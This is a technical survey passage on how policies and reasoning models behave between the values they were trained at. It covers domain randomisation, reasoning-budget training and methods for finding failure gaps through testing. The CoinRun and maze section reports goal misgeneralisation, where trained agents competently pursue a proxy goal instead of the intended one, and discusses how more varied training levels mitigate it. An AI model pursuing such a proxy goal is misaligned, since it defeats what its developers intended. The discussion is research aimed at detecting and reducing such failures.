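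Training over a small range of values can also bring a large benefit. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a flying robot that balances a pendulum. One was trained with fixed physics, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response that changed by up to 10% every ten episodes. The randomised policy scored slightly lower in training, at 398 against 428. In 1,000 test episodes with random physics, it scored 643, compared with 440 for the fixed policy.

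The fixed policy's test score was slightly higher than its training score, so the new physics may not have hurt its performance. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because training scores usually include poor early episodes and random exploration. Still, the randomised policy may have been better at the task whatever the physics. Testing both policies with the original physics would settle this, and repeating the training would show whether one of the runs was lucky.

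Widening the range of an irrelevant parameter can also reduce performance. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes CartPole agents trained from images with random colours, with ten seeds per condition. Ordinary randomisation worked less well with a larger range of colours, although colour has no effect on how the pole moves. The agent's return also varied a lot between colours, which suggests, according to the paper, that it had learned different behaviours for different colours. A penalty that encouraged the same response to every colour made training much less sensitive to the size of the range.

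### How often each value appears

Two training sets can cover the same range but weight parts of it differently. As *Physical AI* points out, including the true value in the range helps little if training almost never draws values near it. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) argue that the distribution of training values strongly affects how well a policy works in the real world, and that developers should optimise it instead of setting it by hand.

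Xu and colleagues tested weighting without changing the range. They trained simulated robots with seven physical parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their defaults. One group of policies sampled the range uniformly. For another, Active Dynamics Preference favoured settings where the agent's predictions of future reward were poor and settings it had rarely visited. The table gives the average return over 1,000 test settings, using five seeds:

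| Robot | Uniform sampling | Active Dynamics Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 804 ± 464 | 956 ± 644 |
| Walker | 1738 ± 1033 | 2155 ± 1037 |
| Half-cheetah | 3048 ± 653 | 3093 ± 649 |
| Ant | 1733 ± 345 | 1793 ± 299 |

Active sampling did better on all four robots, but two of the differences were tiny compared with the spread. The test settings ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 times the defaults. If the draws were uniform, the chance that all seven parameters fell inside the trained range was less than 1 in 30,000, so these scores almost entirely measure extrapolation.

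The method also changes the order in which the policy trains on the values. For the hopper's foot mass, it mostly chose values near the default at first and moved towards light and heavy feet later. A policy could benefit from this order even if the number of episodes at each value stayed the same. Replaying the same episodes in random order would separate the effect of the order from the effect of how often each value was chosen.

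How often each setting is sampled also matters when the range includes impossible settings, because episodes there yield little reward whatever the agent does and so teach it little. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) describes a method that gradually shifts training towards settings where the agent can succeed. Agents trained this way learned faster and reached better final performance than agents trained with a fixed distribution, even though the test range also included unsolvable settings.

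### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, changing how often certain values appeared in training changed which goal an agent pursued. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles that vary between levels, and collects a coin that is always at the far right. The training grid therefore contains only one value for the coin's position relative to the level.

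Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. They report that this behaviour was consistent across several seeds. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had led to the same behaviour, and so to the same reward. They call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

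They then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of 2% was enough to make the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more. This nearly isolates the effect of the training values, because the game and the training method stayed the same, but it changes both the weight and the spacing of those values. With 100,000 training levels, for example, 2% would supply 2,000 new coin positions.

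In the two-route example, the policy changed only when c = 1 had a weight of more than 40%. A much smaller weight can work in CoinRun because the coin is visible. Going to the coin is the right choice in every level, so an agent that learns to do so loses no reward in the other 98%. The agent with hidden routes has to give up reward at some values to gain it at others, so its choice depends on how much weight each value has.

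How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it has learned to seek it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only with the coin at the right-hand end. It still got the coin in 59% of 50,000 levels where the coin was placed at random, because a character running to the right often passes through the coin. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, even when they had trained without randomly placed coins, so the coin had some effect on their behaviour.

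An agent can learn to find coins throughout a level from training positions that cover only part of it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also generalised to coins elsewhere, most of them far outside that range. Varying the coin's position within the range seems to have been enough to teach the agent that the coin mattered.

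Small changes in position had less effect in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner. They enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner first adds little time when the cheese is always nearby.

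*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports an even more persistent failure in a similar maze. Most training levels had the cheese in the corner, and the rest had it elsewhere in a larger region around the corner. Agents trained with ordinary domain randomisation did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, whatever the size of that region. Methods that choose levels by *regret*, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return, used the levels with cheese outside the corner more often, because an agent that goes to the corner has high regret on those levels. In some cases, agents trained with these methods learned to go to the cheese.

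## Language models trained at a few reasoning budgets

For a language model, the parameter can be a limit on the model's own work, whereas in most of the cases so far it described the world around an agent. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a *reasoning budget* is the number of tokens a model may use for this reasoning. Users can often enter any whole number, so the budget is nearly continuous, but developers may train at only a few values. The right output also depends on the budget. With 500 tokens the model should look for a shortcut, whereas with 10,000 it has room to try several methods and check the result.

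### Seed-OSS and multiples of 512

ByteDance released Seed-OSS, an open language model with 36 billion parameters, in August 2025. The announcement, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025), lists flexible control of the reasoning budget as a key feature. But the model card, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025), recommends multiples of 512 tokens, such as 512, 1K, 2K, 4K, 8K or 16K, because the model was trained extensively at those values. For budgets below 512, it recommends 0, which makes the model answer directly.

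The card doesn't make clear how coarse this training grid is. If training covered every multiple of 512, the fill distance is 256 tokens, meaning that no budget in the range is farther than that from a trained one. If it covered only the six examples, the fill distance is about 4,000 tokens, and 12K is a multiple of 512 that training never used. The six examples are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which may suit the task better because 500 extra tokens make far more difference at a budget of 512 than at 16,000.

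The advice for small budgets is to round down to 0, even from 500, which is much closer to the trained value of 512. Rounding down keeps the model within the user's limit, and answering directly can also be more accurate. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 200 questions from each of two maths sets, with a tight limit on the combined length of reasoning and answer. On the easier set, the model got 89% right without reasoning and 57% with it. On the harder set, the scores were 48% and 20%. Presumably the model often ran out of tokens before answering when it reasoned first. Seed-OSS writes its answer after the reasoning budget runs out, so a small budget should reduce its accuracy less.

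Seed-OSS receives the budget as part of its prompt, so its response to an unfamiliar number depends partly on how it encodes numbers. While reasoning, it periodically writes how many tokens it has used and how many remain. In the model card's example, with a budget of 512, it does this after 129, 258 and 393 tokens, then writes that the budget has run out and starts its answer. With a budget of 700, it might subtract wrongly or stop at a familiar total such as 512, but this is a guess, because ByteDance Seed reports no failure at other values. In the card's curves, scores on hard maths and programming rise with the budget, while scores on an easier instruction-following test fluctuate. The card doesn't compare trained budgets with untrained ones.

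### Stated budgets and enforced budgets

A developer can state the budget and rely on the model to keep to it, or use software that counts the tokens and cuts the reasoning off.

Stating a budget has little effect on a model that hasn't trained with one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test on school maths problems in which Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was the same across budgets. The length of its reasoning depended mostly on the problem, much as a parameter-blind policy's actions depend only on its other observations.

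When software enforces the budget, it usually inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and then lets the model answer. The model doesn't need to be given the number, so it can't misread it, but it may never have had to answer from unfinished reasoning. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that Qwen3.5-4B hit a 4K limit on 96% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Ending the reasoning at the limit and prompting for an answer raised accuracy by 56 points.

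### BudgetThinker

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, trained models to follow a stated budget and also enforced it. The prompt gives the number, and software inserts eight *control tokens* into the reasoning at equal fractions of the budget. They come every 500 tokens with a budget of 4,000, and every 625 with a budget of 5,000. A budget not used in training therefore produces the same tokens at a new spacing, and the model can pace its reasoning by the fraction left without interpreting the number. On maths problems, this worked better than using no control tokens or inserting them at fixed intervals of 50 or 250 tokens.

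Training had two stages. In the first, the models learned from 41,000 worked solutions, each with a budget equal to its length rounded up to a multiple of 50. Wen and colleagues left out reasoning longer than 10,000 tokens, so this grid was fine and reached about that far. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, they used budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 in turn, then a random mixture of the four. The reward combined correctness, format and length. For an answer of length ℓ under a budget B, the length part was

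max( 1 − γ((B − ℓ)/B)², 0 )

with γ = 1 for answers within the budget and γ = 16 for longer ones. An answer that used half the budget earned 0.75 of this part, while one that overran by a quarter earned nothing.

Wen and colleagues tested budgets from 500 to 10,000. The table shows how often the smaller model finished within the budget on its own, on 500 maths problems:

| Latest training budget | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
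|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47% | 68% | 76% | 86% |
| 4,000 | 63% | 79% | 86% | 94% |
| 3,000 | 66% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 87% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Mixture of all four | 80% | 95% | 95% | 97% |

Adherence at a budget of 2,000 rose from 66% to 87% once training used that budget. However, it had already risen by 19 points while training used only larger budgets, and adherence at 10,000 kept rising although reinforcement learning never used that budget. Much of the improvement seems to come from answers getting shorter in general, since shorter answers fit any budget more easily.

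Accuracy changed much less than adherence to the budget. At a budget of 2,000, accuracy was 80% after the first step, still 80% just before training at 2,000, and 84% just after. When the model exceeded its budget, software cut off its reasoning and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer, so going over often did not reduce accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of the difference in adherence.

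The scores in these tables don't show how the model performs at budgets between those it was trained on. Three of the four test budgets were in the training mixture, and the fourth, 10,000, is larger than any in it. Accuracy at 10,000 was 87%, slightly higher than at 6,000. On a harder set of competition problems, the trained and original models both scored 29% at 10,000. A direct test would compare accuracy at 5,000 with accuracy at 4,000 and 6,000, though the first stage of training may already have included 5,000.

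### Models trained with full reasoning and none

*Hybrid* reasoning models have one mode with full reasoning and another with none, so their training grid may contain only the two ends of the range. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that models trained on both modes also cope with partial reasoning, and says this ability is "not explicitly trained but emerges naturally". When the reasoning reaches the user's limit, software inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model has to answer now.

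*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), however, reports two problems with enforcing short reasoning budgets after the first stage of training. In that stage, the developers had added direct answers, with the reasoning removed, for about 10% of the prompts. Under short budgets, the model wrote longer final answers, in effect moving its reasoning there. It also often continued as if the reasoning hadn't ended, producing a second end-of-reasoning marker later.

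Both problems disappeared after the developers added examples with the reasoning cut to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and the correct final answer left in place. Other training data changed at the same stage, but the new examples are the likely reason because they directly target these faults. The model can also overrun its budget slightly, because the software waits up to 500 tokens for a line break before it ends the reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes later models that were also trained for enforced budgets.

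Even a budget of zero can fall outside the budgets a model was trained on if software enforces it in the wrong mode. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared reasoning mode with an empty thought against reasoning switched off, on questions about images and video. The models generated no reasoning in either setting, but Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty thought. The two prompts for these models differed only in a line or flag that set the mode, while those for the Qwen3.5 models were identical.

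*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that limiting reasoning to between 2K and 12K tokens could beat unrestricted reasoning on some tasks, possibly because the limit stopped the model from repeating itself. A good score at an intermediate budget may therefore reflect a weakness at the full budget rather than good interpolation.

### Mid-Think

In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured performance between full reasoning and none, and found another way to produce an intermediate amount of reasoning. They tested Qwen3-14B on 500 maths problems. The last column below is a baseline, calculated as the accuracy expected from randomly choosing full reasoning or none for each problem, in proportions that use the same average number of tokens.

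| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 899 | 86.3% | – |
| Cut off at 2K | 2,673 | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| Cut off at 3K | 3,315 | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Cut off at 4K | 3,793 | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| Cut off at 5K | 4,136 | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| Mid-Think | 2,589 | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| Full reasoning | 4,904 | 94.4% | – |

Accuracy doesn't drop sharply between the two modes, and the small dip at 4K could be due to chance. But cutting the reasoning off does no better than the random mixture, so the partial reasoning adds little beyond what the two trained modes offer.

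Mid-Think makes a model reason for a moderate length without extra training. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models start to reason when their output opens with "Okay", the usual first word of the reasoning they trained on, and that blank lines after an empty reasoning section have the opposite effect. Mid-Think puts both cues in the prompt.

Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% on the same problems when the word was "Okay", but 82.2% when it was "We", slightly below its score with no reasoning. "We" worked well for another model, whose training examples began with "We need". The behaviour between the two modes therefore depends on how the training examples happened to be worded. Mid-Think also offers only one intermediate level, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't produce an arbitrary budget.

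### Training under a single limit

Zavidnyi and colleagues studied models that trained under one fixed limit and never received it as an input. During reinforcement learning, an answer that hit the limit earned no reward. They also fine-tuned the model on two sets of its own correct answers, one with reasoning that ended naturally within 4K tokens and one with longer reasoning that they cut at 4K. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on 60 competition problems:

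| Training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 9% | 34% | 65% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning with an 8K limit | 23% | 50% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Short, naturally complete reasoning | 0% | 8% | 30% | 64% | 83% |
| Reasoning cut at 4K | 7% | 19% | 26% | 38% | 40% |

Training with the 8K limit helped greatly at 8K and still helped at twice that budget, but at 32K the model did worse than the original. It had learned to write short answers whatever the limit. The same reversal occurred in all 18 main training runs, across three model families. Each model trained at a single limit, so these losses are failures of extrapolation. They suggest that BudgetThinker's test at 10,000, less than twice its largest reinforcement-learning budget, may have been too close to the training range to reveal a similar loss.

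The last row seems to contradict the Nemotron result, where training on truncated reasoning helped. This is probably because Nemotron's developers mixed truncated examples with other data, while Zavidnyi and colleagues used only truncated examples, so their model learned to always stop reasoning early.

Models trained under a 4K limit also show how well an intermediate budget can work. On the competition problems, they beat the original model by 35 points at 4K. Enforcing the budget on the original model and prompting it for an answer gained only 9 points, so at this untrained budget it was still about 26 points behind, even though it could produce answers. Extra practice at maths may explain some of that gap, but the trained models did much worse than the original at 64K, so they weren't simply better at the problems.

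### Effort settings

Many models in 2026 offer effort settings, often named levels such as "low" and "high". If users can choose only among trained levels, the model never runs at a value between them, just as a collision-avoidance system that rounds its inputs never runs its network off the grid. The developer still has to decide what each level means. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with controllable effort and an exponential penalty on tokens, which discourages long reasoning but doesn't fix its length.

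The levels don't always change the amount of reasoning much. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote almost the same number of tokens at every level on arithmetic, and token counts differed far more between tasks than between levels. In the paper's interpretation, the setting is an upper limit, and training largely determines how much of it the model uses.

Higher effort can also make answers worse. *CaveBench* (2026) compares low and high effort on 200 questions about physical mechanisms. With higher effort, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol rose from 40% to 100% on one mechanism and fell from 70% to 50% on another, though each had only ten episodes. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) covers eight models and four benchmarks, and finds that higher effort often raises overall success but can fail tasks that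 lower effort solves. When answers can be checked reliably, it recommends starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a failure.

A middle setting can also produce its own pattern of failures. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a cooperative bomb-disposal game, with 216 episodes at each of three reasoning settings. Teams succeeded in 20% of episodes without reasoning, 31% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 60% with no limit. The number of teams that never acted fell from 71 without reasoning to 36 with the limit, then rose to 51 with no limit. Wrong actions increased from 97 without reasoning to 109 with the limit, so limited reasoning made teams more likely to act but no more accurate.

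## Finding gaps between training values

In the sine-wave example, a network that output zero everywhere was exactly right at its three training values and wrong by 1 halfway between them. A developer who tested it only at those three values would see a perfect score, however many tests they ran. Testing only at the training values measures how well the network fits its training data, not how well it does between them. This mistake is easy to make because round numbers are convenient for both training and testing. For example, someone could train a language model at reasoning budgets in multiples of 512 tokens, test it at 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384, and never try a budget between the trained ones.

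A test grid can also be too coarse to reveal a gap. When Xu and colleagues tested Active Dynamics Preference on single parameters, they trained between 0.8 and 1.2 times the default and tested from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Only 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 were in the trained range, so a robot that fell over only at 0.9 would have done well at all three.

### How an average hides a narrow failure

Suppose a policy always succeeds except in one interval that covers 2% of the range, where it always fails. Its average success rate is 98%, the same as a policy that fails in 2% of episodes at every value. But a customer whose floor lies in that interval would see the first policy fail every time.

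Common ways of reporting results make such a failure even harder to see, so finding gaps requires looking at each test value separately. Benad and colleagues ran ten episodes at each of 20 random settings inside the trained range and averaged the returns. If failures cover 2% of the range, 20 random settings have a 67% chance of missing them all. If one setting does fail, the average success rate falls by only five percentage points. The interquartile mean, which Ndir and colleagues report, can hide the failure completely because it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores. If one test value in 20 fails in every episode, its scores make up 5% of the total number and all fall in that quarter.

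### Random and evenly spaced tests

If failures cover a share p of the range, the probability that n independent random tests include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.02, 50 tests give a probability of 64%, and it takes 149 to reach 95%.

Alternatively, a developer can divide the range into 50 equal cells and test the midpoint of each. Neighbouring tests are then 2% of the range apart, so at least one falls inside any failing interval of that width. If the policy fails consistently throughout the interval, the tests are certain to find it.

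| Width of the failing interval | Random tests for a 95% chance | Evenly spaced tests to be certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 2% | 149 | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

Evenly spaced tests are certain to find a failure only if the failures form a single interval. If they form two intervals of 1% each, both could fall between tests, while random tests are as likely to find a failure as before. Evenly spaced tests can also line up with a repeating pattern, as the training samples did with the sine wave. Shifting the whole test grid by a random fraction of a cell makes it unlikely that they line up every time, and the tests still can't miss an interval of 2%.

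If 149 random tests all succeed, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the policy fails on less than 2% of the range. If 50 evenly spaced tests all succeed, no interval covering 2% or more of the range fails consistently, but many narrower ones could.

### Several parameters

With three parameters, keeping the same spacing along each one takes 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 tests. Whether a developer needs that many depends on the shape of the failing region:

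| Failing region | Share of all settings | Random tests for a 95% chance | Evenly spread tests to be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of one parameter's range, whatever the others are | 2% | 149 | 50 |
| A cube with sides of 27% | 2% | 149 | 64 |
| A cube with sides of 2% | 0.0008% | about 374,000 | 125,000 |

The chance that a random test finds a failure depends only on the failing region's share of all settings, not on the number of parameters. The numbers in the last row are large because a failure that requires three parameters to be within narrow ranges at once is extremely rare. Missing such a failure may be acceptable if customers' settings are spread evenly, but not if many customers use the same failing combination.

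The 50 tests in the first row need a design called a *Latin hypercube*, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once. Testing the middle of each slice spaces the tests 2% apart along each parameter's range, but covers only 50 of the 125,000 combinations. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used a random version for a simulated pick-and-place task with parameters such as friction and mass, then added 10,000 tests where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. The extra tests made a model of the failures only slightly more accurate.

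Leaving out parameters that hardly affect performance also reduces the number of tests. Xu and colleagues found that changing the shin mass or foot friction of a simulated running robot from 0.2 to 2.0 times the default caused no decline in performance. The reduction is larger when there are more parameters, since testing every combination of ten values for each of seven parameters would require ten million tests.

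### Noisy outcomes

If a policy fails in only half of its episodes within the bad interval, the 50 evenly spaced tests would have about a 50% chance of showing the problem. Running five episodes at each value would raise this to 97%. Testing 250 evenly spaced values once each would give the same chance, since five of them would fall in the interval, and would also detect narrower failures that happen every time. New values are therefore at least as useful as repeats for detection alone.

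The developer needs to run several episodes at each value to tell a gap from chance failures. If the policy also fails in 5% of episodes everywhere else, one episode at each of 50 values would produce about two or three failures even without a gap. With 20 episodes at each value, the developer could investigate any value with five or more failures. A value with a 50% failure rate would reach that threshold 99% of the time, and an ordinary value only about 0.3% of the time. This takes 1,000 episodes. Running a few episodes at every value and adding more where the first results look bad takes fewer.

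Graded scores can reduce the number of repeats needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies and could tell them apart sooner by measuring progress through a task than by recording only success or failure. For example, recording that a gripper touched the object but dropped it gives more information than recording only that it failed.

### Guided search

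When each test is expensive or there are many parameters, earlier results can help decide what to test next. The search that found camera and lighting failures for image classifiers worked this way. In control, the usual steps are:

1. Choose a failure score that gets worse as the policy gets closer to failing, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during an episode.
2. Run some initial tests and fit a model that predicts the score at untested values. Alternatively, keep the values with the worst scores and make new candidates by changing or combining them, which is called evolutionary search.
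3. Test the candidates with the worst predicted scores, or those where the model is least certain.
4. Add the results, update the model or the candidates, and repeat. After a failure, test nearby values to find the edges of the failing region.

Once a developer has found one failure, mapping the rest of the gap can take relatively few tests. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), one method needed 400 simulations to find the first failure of an F-16 flight controller, but only 100 more to find another 49. For a single parameter, a developer can locate the edge of the gap by repeatedly testing halfway between a failing value and a successful one. If the two values start 2% of the range apart, five tests locate the edge to within about 0.06% of the range.

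### How much guided search saves

The savings depend on how rare failures are. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results from a yearly competition between tools that search for inputs that make a control system break a requirement. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One requirement was that a car's automatic transmission should stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random testing found a violation in three of its ten attempts, after an average of 932 simulations. ForeSee, a guided tool, found one in all ten, after an average of 40. If the simulations from the seven failed attempts are included, random testing needed about 4,400 per violation, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on only three successes.

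Random testing needed 7.6 simulations on average for an easier requirement, a limit on engine speed. ForeSee needed 52 and failed in three of its ten attempts. These results show the value of guided search, but they don't measure how common gaps between training values are, because the inputs in both cases were throttle and brake signals that changed over time.

Savings can also be modest. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), random testing needed 182 environments on average to find a failure, and a search guided by a statistical model needed 123. *Where World Models Break* (2026) reports a larger difference for models that predict an agent's surroundings. With 64 tests from 12,016 candidates, random search reached a preset failure score in 11% of runs, a standard guided search in 41% and the paper's own method in 55%.

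*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records from an agent's training to guide the search. It trained a model to predict how an episode would unfold from a given starting configuration, then ran the 50 most suspicious configurations in the real simulator. The table compares its best results with random testing and gives the share of configurations in the training records on which the final agent failed.

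| Task | Numbers in a configuration | Final agent's failure rate | New failures in 50 tests, guided | New failures in 50 tests, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 24 | 1.4% | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 47 | 6.6% | 21.5 | 4 at most |
| Driving from camera images | 24 | 12.8% | 12.2 | under 1 |

At a failure rate of 1.4%, random testing would need about 1,000 parking episodes to find 14.5 failures. Guided search found as many in only 50 new episodes, but its models had already been trained on about 5,100 recorded ones. Guided search is therefore worthwhile if the training records already exist. Its advantage for driving is harder to interpret. With a failure rate of 12.8%, 50 random tests should have found about six failures, so they may have used easier roads than the training records.

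Old results are also an unreliable substitute for new tests. When Xu, Wang and colleagues reran the recorded configurations with the final agent, 2% to 10% of the outcomes changed, depending on the task. The agent had continued to learn after the original episodes, and some outcomes may vary by chance.

A guided search can also keep finding the same problem. In one version of the driving search, about 37 of the 50 tests failed, but 33 of these were exact repeats of known failures, and the other failures mostly showed a single type of behaviour. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes a search that also rewards tests for differing from one another. The number of failures found is not an estimate of how often the policy fails, because the search deliberately concentrates on bad settings.

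### Mapping performance on a real robot

Searching for the worst values and mapping performance across the whole range require different tests. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied mapping with π0, the pretrained robot policy described earlier. They trained it further with tables 1 and 3 inches above a reference level and tested it at 1, 2 and 3 inches. They also varied the camera and the object's position, which gave 2,331 trials over three tasks. Each trial took about a minute, so all of them together took about 39 hours.

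They then used these results to simulate choosing only 100 trials. After 30 random trials, they picked each new one to reduce a model's uncertainty about performance. This method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the accuracy that random testing reached in 100. Accuracy here means how well the model predicted performance over the whole grid, so the saving might be different for finding a narrow failure.

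The policy was trained at heights of 1 and 3 inches, so testing it at 2 inches directly tests interpolation. Changing the height affected performance less than changing the camera or the object's position, but the height changed by only an inch. The policy did much worse at 1 inch than at 3, with the same number of demonstrations at each. The average of those two scores is a poor reference for 2 inches because that height may be easier or harder than either.

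The effects of changing several factors were roughly additive. If this holds for a task, a developer can learn a lot by varying one parameter at a time, which takes 150 tests instead of 125,000. But even if the effects are additive on average, a particular combination could still fail.

### When the score gives no warning

Guided search relies on scores getting worse near a failure. In the two-route task, suppose a policy trained at 0, 0.5 and 1 switches from the risky route to the safe one at 0.7. Its return is 1 up to 0.55, 0 from 0.55 to 0.7, and 0.6 after that. The returns at 0.4 and 0.5 are both 1 and give no sign of the failure at 0.6, so a search based on returns has little advantage over evenly spaced tests.

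A better method is to look for where the policy's actions change. As with the earlier check of a network's slopes, a developer can run the network at many values of c without running any episodes. The developer can then test the policy just below and just above the value where its choice changes. Here, the test below would give 0 and the test above would give 0.6, which shows that the policy switches too late. This method can't find a place where the policy should switch but doesn't.

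### A minimal protocol

For one continuous parameter, a basic test for between-sample gaps has five parts:

1. Test the policy at every training value and at the midpoint between each pair of neighbours, with the same number of episodes at each. A lower score at the midpoints suggests a gap, but similar scores don't rule one out. The two-route policy that switches at 0.7 is right at both midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, but wrong on 15% of the range.
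2. Test it on a shifted grid as well. Moving the training grid by a quarter of its spacing adds a test at 0.625, which reveals the two-route policy's mistake. A finer grid with a random offset can rule out consistent failures wider than its spacing, but not narrower ones.
3. Train reference policies at some of the held-out values, including the worst one and a few chosen at random. A reference that does much better shows that the task there is not simply too hard, but one that does equally badly settles nothing. To check that the missing value caused the failure, add it to the grid and retrain, as with the box-pushing robot.
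4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and look for the worst value in each run before averaging. If ten policies each fail on a different 2% of the range, the average over runs is at least 90% at every value, although every policy has a gap. Several seeds show how reliably a training method avoids gaps, but they don't replace testing the policy that will be used.
5. Report the worst result as well as the mean, along with the number of test values and episodes. The worst of many noisy results looks bad even without a gap. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time everywhere will usually score 85% or less at one of 50 values with 20 episodes each. Running new episodes at the worst value shows whether the low score was bad luck.

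Testing 50 values with five seeds and 20 episodes per seed takes 5,000 episodes, not counting any reference policies. This is practical in many simulators, but on a robot it would take over 80 hours at a minute per episode. A developer could run the full protocol in simulation and use the robot to check the worst values, some midpoints and a few random values, since failures may occur at different values on the robot. Where even a failure over a very narrow range would be unacceptable, the developer needs, as well as tests, either a proof that covers whole intervals, like those for the aircraft networks, or a system that rounds its inputs to checked values.

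## Choosing training values and methods that shrink the gaps

A developer who finds a gap between training values can often shrink it by training at more values, which requires almost no knowledge of the task. When extra values are hard to add, other methods can shrink the gap with fewer values. These methods rely on assumptions about how the task changes with the parameter, and they fail where those assumptions are wrong.

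### Spreading values over one range

In a simulator, the simplest remedy is to draw a new value from the whole range in every episode. Over enough episodes the fill distance shrinks towards zero, and the values can't keep lining up with a pattern in the task, as the three samples did with the sine wave.

The main risk is that a policy without access to the parameter becomes cautious, like the earlier two-route agent that always takes the safe route. Xu and colleagues designed Active Dynamics Preference partly to avoid such caution, but giving the agent the parameter addresses it more directly. According to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work shows that this can improve performance in environments the agent hasn't trained in.

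If the agent can train at only a fixed number of values, *jittering* is a compromise between even and random spacing. The developer divides the range into n equal cells and draws one value at random from each. Neighbouring values are then less than two cells apart, so the fill distance is at most 1/n of the range. With 100 values, the fill distance is at most 1%, compared with 0.5% for an even grid of cell midpoints and typically 2–3% for values drawn independently.

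Jittering also gives a more reliable mix of values. With 100 independent values, the blind agent in the two-route task still had about a 13% chance of learning the risky route. Jittering rules this out with 20 values, because at most one cell contains 0.55, the point where the risky route stops being worthwhile, so the share of values below that point can't reach 0.6.

### Several parameters at once

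A Latin hypercube, described earlier as a way to choose tests, jitters every parameter at once. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, give the formula for n settings of parameters that run from 0 to 1:

x = (l − u) / n

Here l is the cell number, from 1 to n, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Each parameter has its own shuffled order of cells. In the example with seven settings of three parameters, the first setting uses cells 4, 4 and 6, and its values are 0.521, 0.555 and 0.803.

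Covering each parameter evenly doesn't guarantee well-spread combinations. If two parameters used their cells in the same order, every setting would lie near one diagonal of the unit square. The other two corners would be about 0.7 from the nearest setting, however many settings there were. Deng and colleagues warn that random Latin hypercubes often show a milder form of this clustering. A developer can look for a better Latin hypercube by maximising the smallest distance between settings or by minimising the fill distance. Designs that optimise only these distances may cover individual parameters poorly, so statisticians combine them with Latin hypercubes, as *Sequential Designs for Filling Output Spaces* (2023) explains.

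*Low-discrepancy sequences* fill the space evenly one point at a time. For one parameter, the Halton sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. A developer can stop after any value and add more later, but this flexibility makes the spacing less than ideal. Nogales Gómez, Pronzato and Rendas (2021) point out in *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings* that the best single training value is the centre of the range, but the best pair doesn't include it.

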